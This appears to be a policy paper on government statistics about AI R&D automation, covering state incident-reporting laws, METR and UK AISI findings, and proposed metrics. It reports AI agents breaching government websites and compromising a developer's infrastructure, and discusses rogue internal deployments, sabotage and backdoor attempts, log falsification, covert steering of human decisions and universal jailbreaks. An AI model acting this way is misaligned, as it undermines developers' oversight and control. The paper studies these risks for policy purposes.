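# Publishing delayed, aggregated and anonymized government statistics on frontier AI development

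## Why data on automated AI research stays private, and what a statistical release would change

Official statistics on frontier AI development would be figures that a government compiles from confidential company reports and publishes after a delay, in aggregate and without naming companies. The reports would come from frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. No government appears to publish such statistics yet. The case for publishing them rests mostly on AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do part or all of AI research and development. This automation could change how fast AI improves and how well people can supervise the work, and the companies hold nearly all the good evidence about it.

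### How AI systems do AI research

Teams improve AI models by repeating a cycle. They propose an idea, such as a new way to filter training data, design an experiment to test it, write the code, run it on a cluster of chips, watch for crashes, read the results and decide what to try next. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of company researchers, officials and academics. It divides the work roughly between research scientists, who choose the questions and interpret the answers, and research engineers, who write and fix the code, build datasets and keep experiments running.

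AI systems first became useful in the engineering side of AI research. One researcher at the workshop said that a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, if the task was well chosen. An employee of a frontier developer used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training later models. Developers also use models to grade other models' answers and to filter training data, jobs that once needed human judgement.

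Those anecdotes are already old. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that the company's Claude models produced more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase, and that its engineers shipped roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Models are also doing some of the scientists' work. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes an Anthropic project in which models had to propose and test hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97 percent performance improvement, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days.

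The reason to expect faster progress is a feedback loop: better models do more of the research, which yields better models sooner. How far the loop runs depends on the work that AI systems cannot do. Toner and colleagues borrow Amdahl's law from computer science to make the point. If AI speeds up a fraction $p$ of the work by a factor $s$, the whole goes faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $s = 10$, research runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if $s$ were infinite, it would run only five times as fast, because the remaining fifth would take as long as before. Anthropic's figure of 80 percent of code is not a value of $p$, since writing code is only part of research. People who expect an explosion in capabilities argue that $p$ will
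 rise towards one as models improve. Others expect a fizzle, in which machines do most of the research but each further gain requires more work than they can supply. Another possibility is that humans keep discovering new kinds of work that only they can do.

It is not yet clear from the evidence which of these pictures is right. According to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested that its recent Mythos models had set a new, higher trend in capability growth, while independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. More data might not settle the matter. Toner and colleagues found that each camp at the workshop could explain away contrary findings, with one side seeing a source of future growth where the other saw a bottleneck. They still wanted better indicators, partly because the bad scenarios could arrive with little warning. Automation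 could leave researchers with less understanding of what their systems are doing and everyone else with less time to respond, and a large acceleration could take place inside a company with few outward signs until the resulting systems were put to use outside it.

### Why outsiders see so little

The public data consists mostly of benchmarks, which are standardized tests of what a model can do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect real-world automation. For example, two companies could have equally good coding models, but one might let its model run experiments overnight while the other has an engineer check every line its model writes. The difference would show up in records of staff time, computing budgets and code review, which only the companies hold.

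Toner and colleagues give three reasons why such information is published piecemeal. Companies have little incentive to spend effort collecting it. Some of it is commercially sensitive, since the way a developer uses models in its research can be part of its lead over rivals. And companies may release figures selectively, to support a story that attracts investment. This last reason raises doubts about Anthropic's 80 percent figure. The company published it while preparing to sell shares to the public and while arguing that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, a position quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The figure may well be right, but an outsider cannot tell whether other developers would count merged code in the same way, or whether Anthropic would have published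 a less striking figure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says that Anthropic has also reported measures of contributor productivity, of resources used and of its ability to oversee and interrupt AI agents, but has not proposed a level at which any of them should trigger limits. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes that in December 2025 OpenAI described self-improving AI as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.

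Voluntary disclosure more generally has been getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Among companies in both editions, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, but Google lost only 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2, so the fall in the average overstates the decline at some of the most important developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both scored zero on the indicators for computing power, which include how a developer divides it among its teams, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). None of the 100 indicators covers how much of a developer's research is done by AI systems.

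With so little data published, the public has had to rely on what developers' employees say. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) covered the statement the next day, and by early August Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed, and both companies endorsed the statement. The signatories wanted the option to slow down later but did not call for a slowdown now.

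The letter is hard to weigh as evidence. Its full text, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), contains no data, only the statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories know things that outsiders do not, but they are a self-selected group. A tally in the same post, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, put them at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, concluded that the public and policymakers cannot decide democratically about the pace of AI without the information to do so. IFP similarly concluded that testing the letter's claims properly takes more than open letters and companies' private studies.

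The next large disclosure came through the press in November 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They also said that staff were debating whether to deploy future frontier models only inside the company. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

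Unreleased models are clearly ahead of public ones, since an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody outside the companies can say how far ahead they are, in months or on any common scale. Yet Toner and colleagues had already listed the gap between the models a company uses and the models it sells as one of the easier indicators to collect, and a government could have collected it with a routine form.

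### Delay, aggregation and anonymization

Statistical offices have long handled a similar problem in ordinary business. A shop's competitors would like to know its monthly sales. A national statistical office collects these figures confidentially from many shops, combines them, and some weeks later reports the change in total retail sales, such as a rise of 0.4 percent. The public can then see whether people are spending more, without any shop's sales being revealed to its competitors.

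The office aggregates the figures on the forms by combining several companies' figures into a total, average or range. It anonymizes them by removing names and any other detail that would identify a company. It delays them by publishing some time after the period they cover, an interval known as the release lag. Suppose four frontier developers told a government that AI systems wrote 50, 70, 80 and 90 percent of their new code between January and March. Publishing the four numbers without names would be anonymization alone. Publishing only the average, 72.5 percent, adds aggregation, and holding it until October adds a release lag of about six months.

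Each step protects against something different. Delay makes a figure less useful to rivals, even if the company is named. Averaging can hide who is ahead, but a recent average may still reveal that the whole field has just jumped. Anonymity is also harder to protect in AI than in retail because there are so few respondents. If one of the four has already announced its 80 percent in a blog post, readers can more easily work out the other figures. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar concern that readers might work out which developer filed an unnamed report from the evaluations it describes.

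### Between full publication and secrecy

The idea that governments should measure AI predates the current worry about automated research. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) wanted governments to track AI continuously, much as they use inflation figures to manage the economy, instead of convening experts whenever a problem came up. They feared that otherwise private interests would fund measurement to suit themselves. They planned to rely mostly on public sources, namely research papers, benchmarks and tests of products on sale, and explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal intellectual property. That limit was sensible in 2021, but it now excludes most of the information that matters, because ordinary customers cannot inspect a model used only inside the company that built it. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder,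 later signed the pacing letter.

Kolt and colleagues also proposed who should receive which information. Only government would receive details of training runs and computing power. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to developers that contribute their own reports. They suggested removing names from some reports to protect developers' reputations, though trusted officials would still see the named versions. They did not include the general public among the recipients. Two years later, Toner and colleagues suggested giving detailed, sensitive reports to government and more general reports to the public. A statistical release is one way to provide the public reports. Reporting provisions in California, New York and at federal level have begun to supply the government reports, though automation is not their main focus.

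The alternatives to a statistical release are to publish everything or to publish nothing. Full publication would tell the public the most, at least at first, but it would also show rivals how the leading developer works and might discourage companies from producing the information. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously. Keeping the data secret within government avoids both problems and lets officials see each company's figures in full. But citizens must then trust officials' conclusions from the reports, and they continue to learn about frontier AI development from letters and leaks.

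Publishing only delayed, aggregated statistics sacrifices timeliness and detail. An average can hide one developer's large lead over the others. It can also hide a widening gap between the models a leading company's staff use and the models available to the public. IFP lists this gap among the dangers because it could concentrate power in that company. Officials would still need confidential reports to watch for both problems, so a public series could only supplement those reports.

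A statistical release is worthwhile if it passes three tests. It has to show the public, better than company announcements do, whether automation is rising and whether human oversight is keeping up. It has to preserve competition, which rules out figures that reveal companies' plans to their rivals or help companies coordinate when they should be competing. It also has to avoid feeding a race in which developers or states sacrifice caution for speed because they fear a rival will get ahead. The third test is the hardest to judge in advance, because a published jump in automation might frighten a developer or state that is behind into cutting corners, or calm one that had imagined something worse.

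## What laws already order and what pooled reports already show

California's emergency-services office must send the state legislature a pooled report on safety incidents at frontier developers by January 1, 2027. A similar New York report is due a year later, and a bill in Congress would add a federal one. These reports resemble official statistics in form, but they count accidents and misbehaving models, and none has to include a figure on how much AI research AI systems now do.

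The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, have each examined models from several companies and published pooled results. METR's work comes closer than any of the laws to showing what happens inside the companies.

### One incident under California's law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to report critical safety incidents. According to National Law Review, these include unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), losses of control that result in death or bodily injury, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

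If engineers at a frontier developer discover that a model they use for internal research has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it, and that this has made a catastrophe materially more likely, the company has 15 days to report the incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). This duty is in section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has only 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

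The company files its report through the confidential portal on Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page, which members of the public can also use. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. If the engineers learn more in April, the company may amend the report.

Cal OES must review the filing. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain it. Officials can share it with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity.

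The incident then goes into the yearly report, which must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous report. An incident discovered in March 2027 would appear in the report of January 1, 2028, about ten months later. Because the date of review determines which report includes an incident, one that occurs in December 2027 but that officials review in January 2028 would wait for the 2029 report. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that other laws forbid it to release. It sends the report to the Legislature and the Governor.

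Section 22757.13 leaves nearly everything else to Cal OES. It does not set categories or a minimum number of companies behind each figure, though with so few developers, a total of one or two incidents may be easy to trace to a company. Cal OES could comply by publishing a single number or a table of incidents by type. The most useful breakdown would use answers to the question about internal use, because it would show how many incidents arose inside companies, which outsiders have no other way to count.

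The section also doesn't require anyone to publish the yearly report, though it will probably become public anyway. The Public Records Act exemption lists what companies and employees send in, but not the yearly report. The state's online register of agency reports has an entry titled *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* and a column for a link to each report once an agency files it. By contrast, the law firm Fisher Phillips says in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* that the Attorney General must publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports, which are also due from 2027.

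### New York's law and the federal bill

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shares much of California's wording. The governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the bill tracker BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. The bill would give the same job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

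| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Federal FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| Loss of control counts | If it causes death or injury | If it causes death or injury | Always |
| First pooled report | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2028 |
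| Recipients | Legislature and Governor | Governor, legislative leaders, heads of two committees in each party | Congress and the President |
| Grounds for leaving information out | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and risk-prevention mechanisms |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, confidential | Every three months, confidential | Every three months, confidential |

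New York's report can be broader than the others. Besides the incident figures, the responsible office, part of the Department of Financial Services, must include "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety" and any changes to the law it recommends. Of the three yearly-report clauses, only this one would plainly let officials add a figure on AI R&D automation without new legislation. They would still need a source for the figure other than New York's incident form, which has the same four items as California's.

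It is less certain whether New Yorkers could read the yearly report. The act lists as recipients the governor, the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and ranking member of a technology committee in each chamber, but does not mention the public. The same section exempts "any report transmitted from the office to another governmental entity" from the state's public-records law. The exemption's position in the section suggests that it concerns copies of incident reports, but read literally it would cover the yearly report too.

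The federal bill has the narrowest pooled report. Section 4(l) covers only anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents that the Under Secretary has reviewed, "if any". Its extra exclusion, for information that would compromise risk-prevention mechanisms, could matter a good deal. For example, a public report might naturally include how often a company's automated monitors caught a misbehaving model and how often a person did, but an official could decide that publishing any such figures would compromise those mechanisms. Section 4(l) also does not require publication, although other parts of the bill do. Large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and redacted audit reports on their websites, and the Under Secretary would have to publish a list of registered large developers.

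The three measures could also interfere with one another. Under SB 53, Cal OES may accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute for its own, even if the federal rule doesn't require companies to report to California. Companies that took this option could drop out of California's count without becoming any safer. New York allows the same substitution but requires the company to send the state a copy of each federal report, which would keep New York's series complete.

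The FRONTIER bill would go further and displace state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws its preemption clause targets. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Illinois measure passed shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier draft of their federal proposal. If Congress enacted the bill, California might produce one or two yearly reports before a federal series with a wider definition took over. The wider definition would probably raise the count at the changeover, and readers could mistake this for a rise in accidents.

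That does not look imminent. The bill was introduced and sent to two House committees on July 23, and it had not moved by September 9, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A week later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act on AI before the midterm elections, though a few senators were still trying. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Republican senators blocked the fast-tracking of two AI safety bills that month, while leading AI executives signed an accord on model safety with President Trump. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill still in committee then will have to be reintroduced.

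The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, so the Commission will also collect confidential reports of this kind.

### What the yearly counts would miss

Lau and colleagues recount that in September 2026 AI companies disclosed new cases in which AI agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing. These cases probably would not appear in New York's count. Under the New York State Senate's definitions, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if the risk was of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model's deception counts only if the model used it against its own developer, outside a test meant to provoke it, and in a way that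 showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

California's category is defined similarly, so its first report could show few incidents or none for a year in which agents broke into government websites. A legislator who read "no critical safety incidents" might reasonably take it as good news. The federal definition would work better because it drops the requirement of death or injury for both stolen weights and losses of control. An agent's escape from its test environment could therefore count even if it hurt nobody.

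A wider definition would still produce a count of things that went wrong, and developers can automate much of their work without any incident. If a developer handed four-fifths of its experiments to AI agents over one year and nothing went wrong, all three yearly reports could be identical to the previous year's.

The summaries of internal-use risk are more relevant. In California and New York, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, by default every three months. Such an assessment would likely cover a company's use of agents to train and test its next model. New York also requires large developers to publish a description of how they assess and manage internal-use risk, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. The FRONTIER bill would create a similar quarterly federal filing.

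All of these summaries would stay confidential. California and the federal bill limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and New York limits it to authorized personnel. The yearly reports have to cover only incidents, so nothing from the summaries has to be published, even in pooled form.

An official would also struggle to pool the summaries, because they contain no common set of numbers to add up. Companies decide what to assess and how to describe it, so one summary might discuss the number of agents at work and another only the company's controls. The summaries may also cover different months, because a developer in California can set another reasonable schedule by notifying Cal OES in writing, and one in New York can do so if the state's office agrees. They can still help an official follow one company.

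The FRONTIER bill would require the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a government-licensed verification organization. The organization would have access to the developer's staff and unredacted records, cover internal use, and report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. Its reports could supply independently checked figures, which the quarterly summaries lack because they rely on the company's own claims. But section 4(l) would not require the Under Secretary to use these reports in the yearly report.

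### The UK AI Security Institute's pooled test results

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows that a government can release pooled findings about companies' models without naming the companies. The institute has tested frontier models since November 2023 and based the report on its work with more than 30 of them. Developers gave it API access, so testers could send a model tasks and read its output but could not inspect the weights. Sometimes they got a model before its release, or a version with different safeguards from the public one.

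The institute made these measurements itself, so readers do not have to rely on companies' own measurements. But its access was limited, and it often could not fine-tune the models (train them further on a particular task). It also did not always build custom software around them. It warns that it may have underestimated what the models can do.

The report labels no company or model, and most of its charts of progress use a line for the best result so far. If model $i$ came out on date $r_i$ and scored $s_i$ on some test, the height of the line at date $t$ is

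$$F(t)=\max_{i:\,r_i\le t} s_i .$$

If three models come out in turn and score 20, 35 and 30 percent, the line starts at 20, rises to 35 and stays there. A score below the record does not move the line, so the chart conceals which companies are behind. This method suits a report on what the most capable AI can do, but it protects the leader much less than an average would, because the height of the line is one model's actual score and the dates on the charts are release dates that anyone can look up.

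Anonymity harmed the public more in the part on safeguards. The institute timed experts as they looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. They needed 10 minutes for one leading model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute found such a jailbreak for every system it tested, but simple, widely known tricks worked on some recent models, while others took specialists many hours. Readers learned that good safeguards are possible and that some companies lack them, but a hospital or school choosing a model could not tell which ones to avoid, and the companies with weak safeguards escaped public pressure.

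The institute held back the details of its high-risk tests so that nobody could use them as instructions. This is hard to object to for questions about biological weapons, but it prevents outside researchers from repeating those tests, so they have to rely on the institute's competence. The report does include some of what a statistical release needs: the number of runs (generally ten per task for each model), margins of error where they apply, and a list of ways the figures could mislead. For instance, the testers sometimes ran an updated version of an older model but plotted the result at the original release date. Since updates tend to improve a model, this makes older models look better at release than they were and makes progress look slower.

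The data were recent by the standards of the state laws. The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, so the newest had been out for only about two months at publication. According to the report, by mid-2025 the best models succeeded more than 40 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert an hour, up from less than 5 percent in late 2023. The length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, success rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. Those levels are now more than a year old. The institute said it aimed to publish regular editions, which a series like this needs because readers can use the trend rather than the levels.

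The institute's autonomy tests include simplified AI research and development tasks, the closest the report comes to covering AI R&D automation. Like other benchmarks, they measure what a model can do when a tester sets the task, not how a company uses it in its own research. Testers cannot learn the latter from API access to a model, however early they get it.

### METR's assessment of four companies

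METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published its first *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how it gained access, by agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information, including how the companies used the models internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside a company could escape the company's control, and testing public products would not have been enough to find out.

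Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the project's structure and agreements, describes the project as a pilot. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies and a public report of more than 300 pages on its findings across all of them. To write these reports, METR had technical access to each company's models and reviewed unpublished information about the models' capabilities, their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and the measures for controlling them.

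Unlike a statutory form, this arrangement gives a company a reason to let outsiders in. The company gets a detailed review of its weaknesses, which it can act on without showing the review to rivals. The public gets a description of the industry from an organization that has examined the private evidence. METR named the four participants, so readers know which companies the findings cover. A government series could also name its participants, and usually would have to, because people want to know whether a total covers most of the industry or only the companies willing to take part.

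METR concluded that agents deployed inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Nobody had to be hurt for METR to report this. The public would not have learned it through either state law. California and New York do collect summaries about the industry's internal use of AI, but those summaries are confidential.

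METR needed agreements with the companies, and a company that dislikes the conclusions can decline to take part again. If one of the four left and the next report were more reassuring, readers could not tell whether the industry had become safer or its most worrying member had gone. California and New York do not rely on consent, because a large developer that withholds a required internal-use summary breaks the law. In New York, the penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Neither state, however, has a duty to publish any of the information it collects.

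## Choosing which figures to publish

A government that wants statistics on AI R&D automation has to choose a few figures that every frontier developer can report in the same way. It cannot get these statistics by pooling the states' internal-use summaries. Chan and colleagues proposed the fullest set of metrics so far, 14 in all, in March 2026. Some measure how much of the research AI systems do. Others measure the effects on the pace of progress or on oversight, which requires people to understand the research process and exercise informed control over it.

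### The 14 metrics and their sensitivity

The metrics fall into four groups according to how a company would collect them. Experimental metrics come from tests on AI systems, survey metrics from questions to researchers, operational metrics from monitoring everyday research, and organizational metrics from records such as budgets, payrolls and permission rules. Each metric has a sensitivity rating, which reflects how much disclosing it could help rivals or embarrass the company.

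| Group | Metric | What a company would report | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. AI R&D evaluations | Scores on tasks such as replicating a research paper | Low |
| | 2. Human–AI comparisons | Results for AI systems, people and mixed teams on the same tasks | Low to moderate |
| | 3. Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage attempts that the company's controls catch | Low to moderate |
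| | 4. Misalignment evaluations | How readily models scheme, sabotage or cheat in tests | Low to moderate |
| | 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed score | Low to moderate |
| Survey | 6. Staff views | Researchers' own estimates of time saved and work sped up | Low |
| | 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | How AI systems contributed to major research decisions | High |
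| Operational | 8. Researcher time | Hours spent coding, running experiments or reviewing AI output | Low to moderate |
| | 9. Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-generated work with defects, by level of review | Moderate to high |
| | 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Moderate to high |
| Organizational | 11. Researcher headcount | Number, seniority and spread of performance | Moderate to high |
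| | 12. Compute distribution | Computing power used for each activity | High |
| | 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a share of R&D spending | Moderate |
| | 14. Permission lists | Actions AI systems may take, and the human approval each needs | Moderate to high |

The ratings mostly rise as the metrics get closer to how a company runs its research. Benchmark scores rate low because companies with good scores already advertise them, and staff surveys rate low because the answers are too subjective for a rival to learn much from them. Metrics on decisions and computing power rate high because they would reveal a company's strategy.

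Several of the metrics are hard to interpret on their own. Automation might reduce the number of researchers a company needs, but it could also make each researcher more valuable until the last tasks are automated, so headcount might rise instead. Chan and colleagues therefore want people to interpret the metrics together. For example, more AI involvement in major decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI-generated work were also rising.

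### Four figures for governments to collect

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments build systems for confidential reporting, perhaps as industry-wide aggregates. They name AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute distribution and capital share as promising candidates. They do not describe a delayed public release, so anyone who wants to publish these figures must argue for doing so separately.

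To measure AI use in high-stakes decisions, a company would survey the people who launch training runs, divide computing power among teams or approve a model's release. They would say whether an AI system proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or flagged a risk that changed the outcome, and whether they adopted its recommendation without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial the system was and describe how they oversaw it. A company could attach these questions to the sign-off forms it already uses. There is no set formula, but one natural statistic would be

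$$\frac{\text{decisions that adopted an AI recommendation largely unchanged}}{\text{all high-stakes decisions}}\times 100.$$

This percentage comes close to showing who is running the research, but it depends on the judgement of people who may prefer to understate their reliance on AI or may not notice it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, cites a trial in which 86 percent of the time people chose the option their AI agent was covertly promoting. The percentage could also change when the way a company makes its largest decisions has not. For example, it would jump if the company started requiring sign-off for hundreds of small training runs and let AI systems recommend most of them.

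Subversion incidents are real attempts by AI systems to undermine AI research, such as sabotaging an experiment, planting a backdoor in production code or manipulating test results. The summary statistic is their number and severity. For each incident, the company would also record the model, the task, how much autonomy the model had, how the company discovered the attempt and whether the behavior looked goal-directed or like a misunderstanding. Attempts count even if the company stops them, so this series would include much that the state incident counts leave out. Its sensitivity is moderate to high because the incidents could reduce confidence in a company's products and expose its weak points.

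A count of incidents depends on how hard a company looks for them. Suppose agents attempt sabotage 30 times in a year and the company catches 12 attempts. The next year it buys better monitoring and catches 24 of another 30. The published count doubles although the agents behave no worse, so the company appears more dangerous after improving its safety.

Governments could reduce this problem by collecting a catch rate alongside the count. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in AI agents' work and measuring how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. If a company caught 40 percent of planted flaws and 12 real attempts, a rough estimate of the true number of attempts would be $12/0.4 = 30$. This estimate is probably too low, because reviewers and models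 behave differently when they suspect a test, which tends to raise the catch rate.

Compute distribution is the amount of computing power a developer uses for each activity. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. The categories include evaluation, experiments, internal inference (running models inside the company, for instance as coding or research agents), external deployment to customers, and each stage of training. A shift towards internal inference suggests more automation, especially if internal inference grows faster than external deployment, since a company that was only expanding would probably use more of both.

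But the distribution also changes with customer demand, investors' wishes and efficiency gains that let a company do the same work with fewer chips. Safety measures can change it too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company shut down a training service on July 20 after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Computing power for reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, fell sharply. In a quarterly series, such a fall would raise the share going to internal inference even if agents did no more research than before.

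How a company distributes its compute is highly sensitive because it reveals how the company's resources compare with its rivals' and how productively it uses them. Publishing percentages would hide the absolute amounts but could still show a company's priorities. Developers guard this information. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR's assessment of Anthropic in late 2026 was the most extensive independent one so far, but a planned check on how much compute went to safety work was dropped.

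### How chip prices can move the capital share

Capital share is the simplest of the four to calculate:

$$\text{capital share}=\frac{\text{computing costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending, including labor, computing and other costs}}\times 100.$$

If AI systems take over people's work, spending should shift from salaries to computing. Companies already track this spending for budgets and taxes, and standard tax definitions of R&D could help make the figures comparable. Chan and colleagues rate the figure as moderately sensitive because it shows the basic structure of a company's spending but not its techniques.

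The capital share can mislead because it can rise for reasons unrelated to automation. For example, a developer might spend $6 billion a year on computing for research and $4 billion on staff and everything else, giving a capital share of 60 percent. The next year, the price of computing rises by half, but the developer uses the same amount of computing and employs the same people to do the same work. Its computing bill is now $9 billion out of $13 billion, and its capital share is 69 percent. A reader could easily mistake this nine-point rise for a large increase in automation.

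A statistical office could correct for this by valuing each year's computing at the previous year's prices, as it does to separate economic growth from inflation. The developer's adjusted share would then stay at 60 percent. The adjustment matters just as much when prices fall. If the price of computing halved while the developer doubled its use to run more research agents, the unadjusted share would not change.

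A very large training run or wasted computing also raises the capital share, so prices are not the only problem. Officials could check the distribution of compute to see whether the extra money went to training or to running agents. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests comparing spending on inference for AI R&D with researchers' salaries, a narrower measure that excludes training runs. This measure still needs a price adjustment, but it tracks the substitution of machines for people much more closely.

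The general idea is older than these papers. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), sent to the US government, suggested asking developers for the ratio of computing to labor in their R&D spending. If these are the only costs, a ratio $r$ corresponds to a capital share of $100r/(1+r)$ percent. At high levels of automation, the ratio shows changes more clearly than the share does, since a rise in the share from 95 to 97.5 percent takes the ratio from 19 to 39. METR also suggested adapting existing federal surveys of business R&D to track spending on automation, so the government would not need a new accounting system.

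### Compute efficiency and the rival lists

Compute efficiency is not among the four, but it is a good candidate for publication. It measures how much less computing power developers need to reach a given level of performance than they needed a year earlier. If $C_t$ is the computing power needed in year $t$, the yearly reduction is

$$\left(1-\frac{C_t}{C_{t-1}}\right)\times 100.$$

If reaching a fixed benchmark score takes half as much computing as it did last year, the reduction is 50 percent, or a doubling of efficiency. Large, sustained gains would be one sign that automated research was producing better methods faster. The figure's sensitivity is low to moderate. Leading companies may be glad to publish it, while those behind would rather not reveal their position. An industry-wide figure is less sensitive because it does not show where each company stands.

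Efficiency can improve through better data or larger training runs as well as better algorithms, and the benefit of some algorithms depends on scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, a neural-network design, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3\times10^{16}$ FLOP. A developer could therefore report a jump in efficiency by training larger models, without discovering anything new. The figure also measures only how much compute developers need to reach an old level of performance, not the best performance anyone can reach.

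The experts at the 2025 workshop described by Toner and colleagues would probably have ranked compute efficiency near the top. Their indicators cover broad AI abilities, benchmarks for AI research tasks and signs of automation inside companies. The workshop report marks three indicators as both especially valuable and especially feasible: the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measurements of progress in AI R&D, and researchers' impressions. Its main example of measuring R&D progress is the change in computing power needed to reach a fixed level of error in training, which is a form of compute efficiency.

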